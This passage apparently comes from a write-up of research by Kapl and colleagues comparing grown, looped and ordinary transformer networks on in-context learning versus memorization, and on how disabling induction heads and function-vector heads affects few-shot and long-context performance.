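To see whether this favours context over memory, Kapl and colleagues trained smaller networks on Chan and colleagues' handwritten characters, keeping the labels fixed so that the networks could use either context or memory. In-context learning appeared early and then declined in favour of memorization. After 40 million steps, the grown and looped networks were better than an ordinary 12-layer network at using context for new characters, but worse at recalling the labels of training characters. This is consistent with the two solutions competing and duplication helping the context solution develop earlier. But the grown network did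 about as well on both tests as an ordinary four-layer network, so starting with few layers may matter more than duplicating them.

Kapl and colleagues used Yin and Steinhardt's method to disable either induction heads or function-vector heads in the language models, sparing the top heads of the other type. When they disabled a large share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three. When the models predicted ordinary text, the damage from disabling induction heads grew with context length. In the grown and looped models, but not the ordinary one, it eventually exceeded the damage from disabling function-vector heads.

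The grown and looped models also improved more between early and late tokens, partly because they predicted early tokens worse. The grown model overtook the ordinary one after about 1,000 tokens, but the looped model, which has fewer parameters, stayed behind throughout. Kapl and colleagues trained only one language model of each kind at each size, so some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs.
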